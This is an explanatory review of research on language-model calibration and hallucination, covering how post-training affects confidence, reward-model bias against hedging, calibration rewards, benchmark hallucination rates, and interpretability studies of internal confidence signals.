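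Xie and colleagues changed the models' training directly, so their finding that supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration is evidence of cause and effect. More reinforcement learning and DPO also reduced the calibration error slightly, but Xie and colleagues attribute this to the gain in accuracy, since the models' confidence stayed as extreme as before. To show that reinforcement learning caused the original damage, they would have needed to start from a model that had not yet gone through it. The fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the repair might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

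Extreme confidence makes a model harder to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in an answer fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions that triggered a look-up from 25% to 31%, because so few of its confidence scores were intermediate. After supervised fine-tuning, the same increase in threshold raised the share from under 2% to over 83%, so an operator could choose how cautious the system should be.

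*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar process called preference collapse. Training on human preferences makes a model favour some replies so strongly that it neglects the alternatives. This carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Further fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant subject greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers without hurting performance. This result, too, shows that the overconfidence is reversible, but it doesn't establish that preference collapse caused it.

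### Why chatbots drop their hedges

Human raters may be part of the reason chat models sound confident. Sharper probabilities alone don't explain the tone, because a model could put 99% of its probability on a reply that begins "I think". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four collections of rated replies that developers had used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters slightly preferred plain statements, which readers tend to take as confident even without emphatic phrases.

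These differences are small and only correlations. Raters may have rejected hedged replies because they were vaguer or more often wrong, rather than because they were hedged. Zhou and colleagues got clearer evidence by testing the reward model directly. They paired questions about capital cities with 30 common openings and compared the scores. Plain openings such as "The answer is" averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training a chatbot on these scores would strongly discourage hedges but do little to encourage claims of certainty.

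Zhou and colleagues found the expected change in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The base models produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the models trained on human feedback did the reverse. A GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning still produced more hedges, which suggests that the feedback stage caused the change. But OpenAI and Meta may have changed other things between versions, so this evidence is also correlational.

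Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested by intervention whether reward models make chatbots overconfident. They first added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of replies from a standard test of reward models. When two copies of a reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even if raters had rejected the reply. The researchers then trained a reward model further to favour high confidence on replies that raters had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected.

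Finally, they trained chatbots with the original and the corrected reward models. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Original reward model, no requests for confidence | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
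| Original reward model, with requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| Corrected reward model, with requests | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |

The two runs with requests for confidence in their prompts differed only in the reward model, so the original reward model's bias caused the difference in calibration between them. When Llama answered directly, the run with the corrected reward model had the lower calibration error on all six test sets. Without requests for confidence, reinforcement learning lowered Llama's calibration error on four of the six sets compared with supervised fine-tuning, but raised it on five for Mistral 7B, the other model in the study.

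The correction barely affected helpfulness. The Llama chatbot scored 8.05 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 8.00 after ordinary training, and 14.1 compared with 14.6 on a set of difficult technical requests. But the correction did little to improve how well the chatbot's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the AUROC of 0.56 is close to chance. The corrected reward model learns what raters preferred, which is only a rough guide to what is true.

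Raters also can't judge calibration from a single reply, since it depends on many answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace confident errors and several other faults to training on each reply in isolation. Developers could check calibration across many replies after training, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that they generally don't, and that standard training therefore continues to degrade calibration.

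### Rewards for accurate confidence

One remedy is to have the model state its confidence during training and to reward it for the accuracy of that confidence as well as its answers. This requires a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. A well-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

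Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the model 1 point for a right answer and then subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence *q*. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model chooses *q*, and it can eliminate the penalty (*q* − *p*)² only by setting *q* equal to *p*. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90% and 0.20 for stating 100%. When the model states its chances accurately, its average reward is *p*², so it also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

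Both parts of the reward are necessary. The Brier penalty alone, like the usual calibration error, would give a perfect score to wrong answers stated with 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules fail even with the point for correctness, including the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident errors without limit. With that rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average when the model reports 50% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues proved that their approach works with scoring rules whose penalties are bounded, such as Brier's.

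They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information to answer. After training, they tested the models on these questions and on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
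| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness, which also encourages guessing, made stated confidence worse on the other sets. The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the training task and halved it on the other sets compared with the base model, to a still high 0.21. It reduced accuracy on the training task by less than 1 point. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

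The calibrated model also wrote longer replies, averaging 249 tokens against 92, because Damani and colleagues had it analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. When they told it to skip the analysis, the average length fell to 113 tokens and the calibration error rose to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

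A version of the method for mathematics had a more serious drawback. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, then applied the calibration reward. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other kinds of questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the model that skipped the fine-tuning. They suspect the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its earlier abilities.

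### Models that use only a few confidence values

A model trained with a calibration reward may learn the right average confidence without learning which of its answers are more likely to be wrong. In September 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reported that the stated confidence of three open reasoning models clustered at a few high values. Fewer than 5% of their responses gave a confidence below 50%, and the clustering was just as visible among wrong answers. When the researchers trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

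The clustering persists because reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model tries. The push towards or away from a value is proportional to how often the model states it:

push on a value = probability of stating it × (its average reward − the model's overall average reward)

If a model says "30%" once in a thousand responses, the push towards that value is at most a thousandth of the difference in reward, even when 30% is the best value. So the model mostly shifts between the high values it already uses.

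The proposed solution, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. The researchers sample 50 responses to each training question and calculate the percentage that are right. Each response's target confidence is halfway between that success rate and its own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 40%, so right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. The targets still average 40%, but they also teach the model to tell its right responses from its wrong ones to the same question.

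The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns what confidence to state from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't imitate mistakes. Across 16 test sets and five methods of reinforcement learning, starting with CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

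## How often are current models confident and wrong?

As of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of difficult factual questions. It answers 79% of them correctly and about 12% incorrectly, although it could have said "I don't know" without penalty. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models give far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones.

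### How to read a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis is a company that compares models from different developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

The test gives each model three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so an error costs one point and abstaining costs nothing. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly:

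hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This third score is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model had answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, so the rate applies only to the other 32.8%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave wrong answers to about 24% of all the questions. The table converts the published figures for Fable 5.1 and the earlier Fable 5 into answers per 1,000 questions.

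| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 654 | 672 |
| Wrong | 220 | 238 |
| Partly right or abstained | 126 | 90 |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Net score | 43 | 43 |

Fable 5.1 was therefore wrong on about 24% of all questions. It attempted 93.4% of them, so about 25% of its attempted answers were wrong. Compared with Fable 5, it gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so its net score did not change. Its hallucination rate still rose by 9 percentage points, partly because the rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, and there were fewer of those.

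### Knowing more and guessing less

When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading models have improved a lot since then, but the old and new scores are not directly comparable because version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Dropping them lowered most models' scores.

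On the new version, Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy. Its hallucination rate works out at about 57%, so when it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%. LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, 8%, although it is too small to have memorised many obscure facts. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

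The two Gemini models have less knowledge than Fable 5.2, at least by this measure. Fable 5.2 has the three best net scores, 67, 65 and 64, at different settings. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and a net score of 64 or less answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly.

Which kind of model is better depends on how serious an error is. Suppose a model with a 4% hallucination rate gets half the questions right. It then gets 2% wrong, for a net score of 48, well below Fable 5.2's 67. If each error subtracted 9 points instead of 1, the same answers would score 32 for this model and about −29 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if it were told about the larger penalty, although earlier models adjusted too little when Kalai and colleagues tried this.

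Memorised test questions probably don't explain the scores. Across 86 models, the net scores on published and unpublished questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. But the questions are deliberately hard, so the 12% figure doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 is wrong in ordinary use.

### Long answers with citations

Many requests call for several paragraphs rather than a single fact, and each paragraph can contain several errors. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model was told to cite sources for its factual claims.

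An automated judge then took a sample of claims from each answer, looked up the cited sources and read them in full where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist as described or did not support the claim. For programming, a single invented package or function counted against the whole response. The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

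| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search fixed most of the faulty references but did less to make the models' claims match their sources. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But the cited source still didn't support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. For example, one model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA and wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only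 that the paper existed would not have caught the error. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models' inability to open PDF files, the main format for many research papers.

Errors also carried over from one reply to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation, and hallucination rates rose with each turn in the three subjects that required citations. In programming, the rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. More reasoning had mixed effects. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate dropped from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, while Opus 4.5's barely changed between its lowest and highest settings.

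In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but little-known and others made up. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure papers, unlike invented ones, leave enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile.

Newer models have replaced every model in this study, so its rates don't describe the chatbots of late 2026. The rates also can't be compared with the AA-Omniscience figures, because Fan and colleagues' "hallucination rate" is mostly a share of claims and includes true claims that have the wrong source. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

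### Questions about public life

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff assessed the replies to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored factual accuracy and whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty, said its information might be old, and gave the same answer over time.

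Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave a single answer to questions on which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Such an answer can be true for a reader in one nation and false for a reader in another, and its wording doesn't show where it applies. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Full Fact's 22 questions are enough to identify kinds of error, but not to measure how common they are across everything people ask.

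### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, presents 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants, for instance with different names or a different layout. At least three of four human raters had to solve the original, and they typically took about a minute.

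Kelly's team asked each of 18 models every question six times. They used the results to calculate how often a model would succeed in one try, in at least one of four tries, in all four tries, and in all 16 tries at a family of four questions (four tries per question). Five of the models appear here.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
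| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences in the first column become large ones in the last, because a model that fails once in 16 tries fails the whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is the share of families it passed, so it failed about one family in thirteen. On a single question asked once, it fails about one time in 45. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) mistook the family figure for the share of easy questions the model fails.

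The middle columns show how consistently a model gets the same question wrong. Their values are almost identical for GPT-6.2 Astra, so when it gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong every time. Asking again exposed the chatbot that invented three titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, but would rarely expose Astra's errors. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, four tries at the same question would give a mixture of right and wrong answers in about 31% of cases.

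These error rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of mostly older ones had failed it. The human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right. Across all the original questions the team drafted, raters did worst at logic and calculation and best at interpreting pictures, while the models did the reverse.

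About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often the position, direction or number of objects. Longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for whole families from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Another 8% of wrong answers fitted a more familiar version of the question, such as the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed.

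Kelly's team also checked whether the wrong answers were hedged. For each question a model got wrong, they had Claude Fable 5.2 read one of that model's failed replies and note whether the reply expressed doubt or offered an alternative. Claude found such hedges in 19% of the replies, and Gemini 4 Carbon, given the same task, found them in 13%. By either count, more than four in five of these wrong answers had no hedge.

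| Developer of the model | Hedged wrong answers, judged by Claude | Hedged wrong answers, judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% | 26% |
| Google | 14% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 7% | 6% |

Anthropic's models hedged the most under both judges, although one judge, Claude, was rating its own developer's models. Their hedges aren't necessarily more useful. Kelly and colleagues didn't label the correct answers for hedging, and if a model hedged just as often when it was right, its hedges wouldn't help users spot errors. OpenAI's best model rarely hedges, but it also gives few wrong answers.

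### Can models predict their own success?

A model could avoid some errors by recognising in advance that a task is too hard for it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models can do this. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that leading models in this study could predict their own success better than chance. The predictions did not improve as models became more familiar with a task, and reasoning models predicted no better than others. Liu and colleagues also note that overconfidence led agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) to make poor decisions.

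People usually become more realistic after they see how they did. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues describe, language models had trouble adjusting their confidence based on their past performance, but the human participants did not. In another study, models debated each other and stated their confidence as they went. They started out overconfident and became more certain as the debate continued. The two sides could end up with confidence levels that could not both be justified, since only one side can win.

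Griot and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when a medical question has no good answer. Their test, MetaMedQA, mixes ordinary multiple-choice questions with ones that are malformed, have altered answers or concern medical concepts that do not exist. Liu and colleagues list the study among those in which models failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that models often abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers. The format may explain part of the difference, because a list of options encourages models to answer more than an open question does. Fan and colleagues also tested newer models. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge as mixed. All these studies tested models that their developers have since replaced.

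### Confidence that depends on the model

Lee's study had six chatbots match three exam answers to their writers, and also tested whether each chatbot's confidence predicted its errors. The table's first two columns come from the basic version of the task, where random guessing would get a third of the matches right. The correlation between confidence and being right covers four versions with different introductions. A negative correlation means that a chatbot tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

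| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

Each chatbot's stated confidence stayed within a narrow range whatever it was judging, close to 88% for DeepSeek V4 and 67% for Claude Fable 5. Lee concludes that stated confidence was a far better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Three of the six models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so a business that sent only their low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would do worse than if it chose answers at random.

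GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost matched its accuracy, but its confidence in individual answers did not distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. It was still a great improvement on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that was right 25% of the time at 86% confidence. GPT-4o never declined to answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably tell a writer's age from an anonymous text.

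After many of the sessions, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked the chatbots to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of the 114 included a form of the word "stereotype". Yet it was the least accurate of the six chatbots and the most confident. It could not learn from these explanations because each session started afresh, but they show that a chatbot can fluently explain an error that it makes repeatedly.

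Lee's 3,225 usable responses all concern the same three texts, which run against stereotype because the youngest person wrote the most formal answer. If a chatbot was especially sure about one text and wrong about it, that text alone would produce a negative correlation. Lee ran the tests in July 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since. Stated confidence can be a better guide to accuracy on other questions, as it was in Kim and Kang's experiment.

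## Does a model have an internal signal of whether it is right?

The confidence that chatbots stated in Lee's study was a poor guide to which of their answers were right. A model could still contain better information about whether it is right than its replies show. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such information in models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them base models.

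In one experiment, researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This difference in accuracy grew with model size. Models of every size judged small models' answers more accurately than large models' answers, perhaps because a large model's mistakes are more plausible.

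Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict their success before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each question, gave the model an extra output, and trained it to predict the share of answers that would be right. The table shows how well the predictions of the 52-billion-parameter model separated questions it could usually answer from those it couldn't, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

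| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python code | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

So the ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question. The model might also have learned which questions are hard for any model, rather than which ones it could answer itself. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions were at least partly specific to each model.

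### Recognising a name

Before it answers, a model might detect whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports patterns in the activations that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar athletes, films and other entities. The researchers found them with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each pattern is a direction in the space of possible activations, and it is stronger the further the activations lie along that direction.

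To test whether a pattern that accompanies recognition also affects the reply, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs and observing how the output changes. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. Recognising a name therefore seems to suppress a refusal that the model would give by default. The researchers found the directions in a base model, but steering along them also changed refusals in the chat version, so chat training probably reused an existing mechanism.

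A model can recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. It may have read a researcher's name many times but never the title of their dissertation. If the name alone suppresses the refusal, the model will guess. This might explain why Fan and colleagues found that models abstained less often on obscure real papers than on invented ones, although nobody has tested the explanation on those questions.

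### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar compared a model's internal information about accuracy with the confidence it states. They used three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured each model's accuracy on each question by having it answer 50 times. They then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

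For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence, which is the number it gave when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

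The weights of a probe also define a direction, so Miao and Ungar could compare the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy but does not use it when it states a number.

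Perpendicular directions don't prove this by themselves, because the two probes' scores will still be correlated if the activations they read tend to rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for each quantity, in case a single pair had missed some overlap. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as for sets chosen at random.

The relationship changed when the prompt asked the model to solve the problem as well as rate its confidence. Miao and Ungar computed one direction from the average difference in activations between high and low confidence, and another from the average difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine similarity of the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. In that case, activations associated with high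 confidence tended to be those associated with wrong answers.

Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading. They prompted the model to give its rating before its solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The reversal therefore seems to come from the instruction to solve the problem.

Miao and Ungar then steered the models along the direction for stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% without steering, 18% when steered strongly down and 86% when steered strongly up. A direction taken from a base model also worked on its chat version, so the overconfidence that often follows post-training doesn't mean the model has lost this direction.

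Finally, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. For Mistral 7B, this cut the calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.351 to 0.033. The improvement confirms that the probe's estimates are useful, but not that the model could have used the information on its own, because the researchers read the estimates and fed them back in.

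### A circuit that raises stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. Two 3-billion-parameter chat models answered factual questions, and each rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers reran the rating step with the correct answer in its place. They selected the cases where this made the model much less confident and traced which components accounted for the change.

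The difference came mainly from a small circuit, or set of connected components, in the middle and later layers. In the Qwen model, removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 75% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. Many of the same components mattered on different sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components away from overconfidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, the calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.570 to 0.020. Weaker steering gave a higher calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 against 0.161. Because the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the stronger steering probably lost some of that separation. A standard statistical correction of the finished ratings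 gave an even lower calibration error, 0.008. Zhao and colleagues present steering mainly as evidence that the circuit causes overconfidence, rather than as the best way to calibrate a model.

They also checked whether the circuit responds to the truth of an answer. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and Qwen answered "architect". The table shows how much the model's preference for high ratings changed on average when they replaced its answers with each of four kinds of substitute. A more negative number means a larger drop in confidence.

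| Substitute | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, reworded | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell about as much when the substitute answer was correct as when it was absurd. The circuit seems to give higher confidence to the model's own answer, whether or not it is true. But Zhao and colleagues searched for this circuit only in cases where inserting the correct answer lowered confidence. Where it raised confidence, they found a different circuit, which shared none of the first one's ten leading components. Their result explains one kind of failure and doesn't show that stated confidence is always unrelated to whether an answer is true.

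### When does a model compute its confidence?

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or do so automatically and keep the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Gemma first answered trivia questions. The researchers then gave it each question and its answer, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

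The line break matters because this kind of language model can use only earlier text at each position. At the line break, the model has processed the question and answer but has no information that a rating will follow. If the activations there already contain the confidence the model later states, the model must have computed it without being asked.

Several interventions suggest that it did:

- Steering the activations at the line break raised or lowered the later rating. It worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, while steering just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.
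- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping activations between two high-confidence cases had much less effect.
- With a short prompt, the researchers blocked the final position from reading the question and answer directly. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from reading the line break changed about 21%.

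So Gemma gathers information about its confidence from the answer, stores it just after the answer and retrieves it for the rating. Kumaran and colleagues think this is the main route but not the only one. With their longer prompt, blocking access to the line break made no difference, probably because the information also travelled through the many tokens of the instructions. They found broadly the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

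They also tested whether the stored information is just a copy of the answer's token probability. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Still, the ratings were slightly worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

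### Noticing an error after giving an answer

Neuroscientists distinguish first-order confidence, which comes from the same signal that produced the decision, from second-order confidence, which comes from a partly separate evaluation of the decision afterward.

The difference between first-order and second-order confidence determines whether a system can discover that it chose the wrong answer. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 55% as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 40%, and always chooses the more probable answer. Its first-order confidence in "Sydney" is 55%. It can report that this is low, but it has no grounds for switching because it rates every other answer as even less likely. A second-order system evaluates how well "Sydney" fits the question once the answer is complete. This evaluation can favour "Canberra", even though the process that produced the answer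 did not. People do something similar when they can't recall a name but recognise that the one they just said is wrong.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when their answers are wrong. Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second one. Gemma labeled 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones as correct.

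Out of every 1,000 answers, about 755 were correct and 245 wrong. Gemma rejected about 78 of the wrong answers and 15 of the correct ones, so a rejection was usually justified. But it accepted about 167 wrong answers, 18% of all those it accepted. Its second attempts raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma chose its answers without any randomness, so this gain can't come from a luckier draw.

If Gemma had only first-order confidence, token probability should predict which of its errors it would reject. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probability predicted rejection no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence scored 0.74 and a probe at the line break after the answer scored 0.96. These scores measure how well each signal predicted Gemma's verdict on its own errors, not how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's stated confidence therefore reflects only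 part of the internal evaluation that leads it to reject an answer.

To test whether the evaluation at the line break affects Gemma's verdict, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, in one layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing those activations from an otherwise normal run had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

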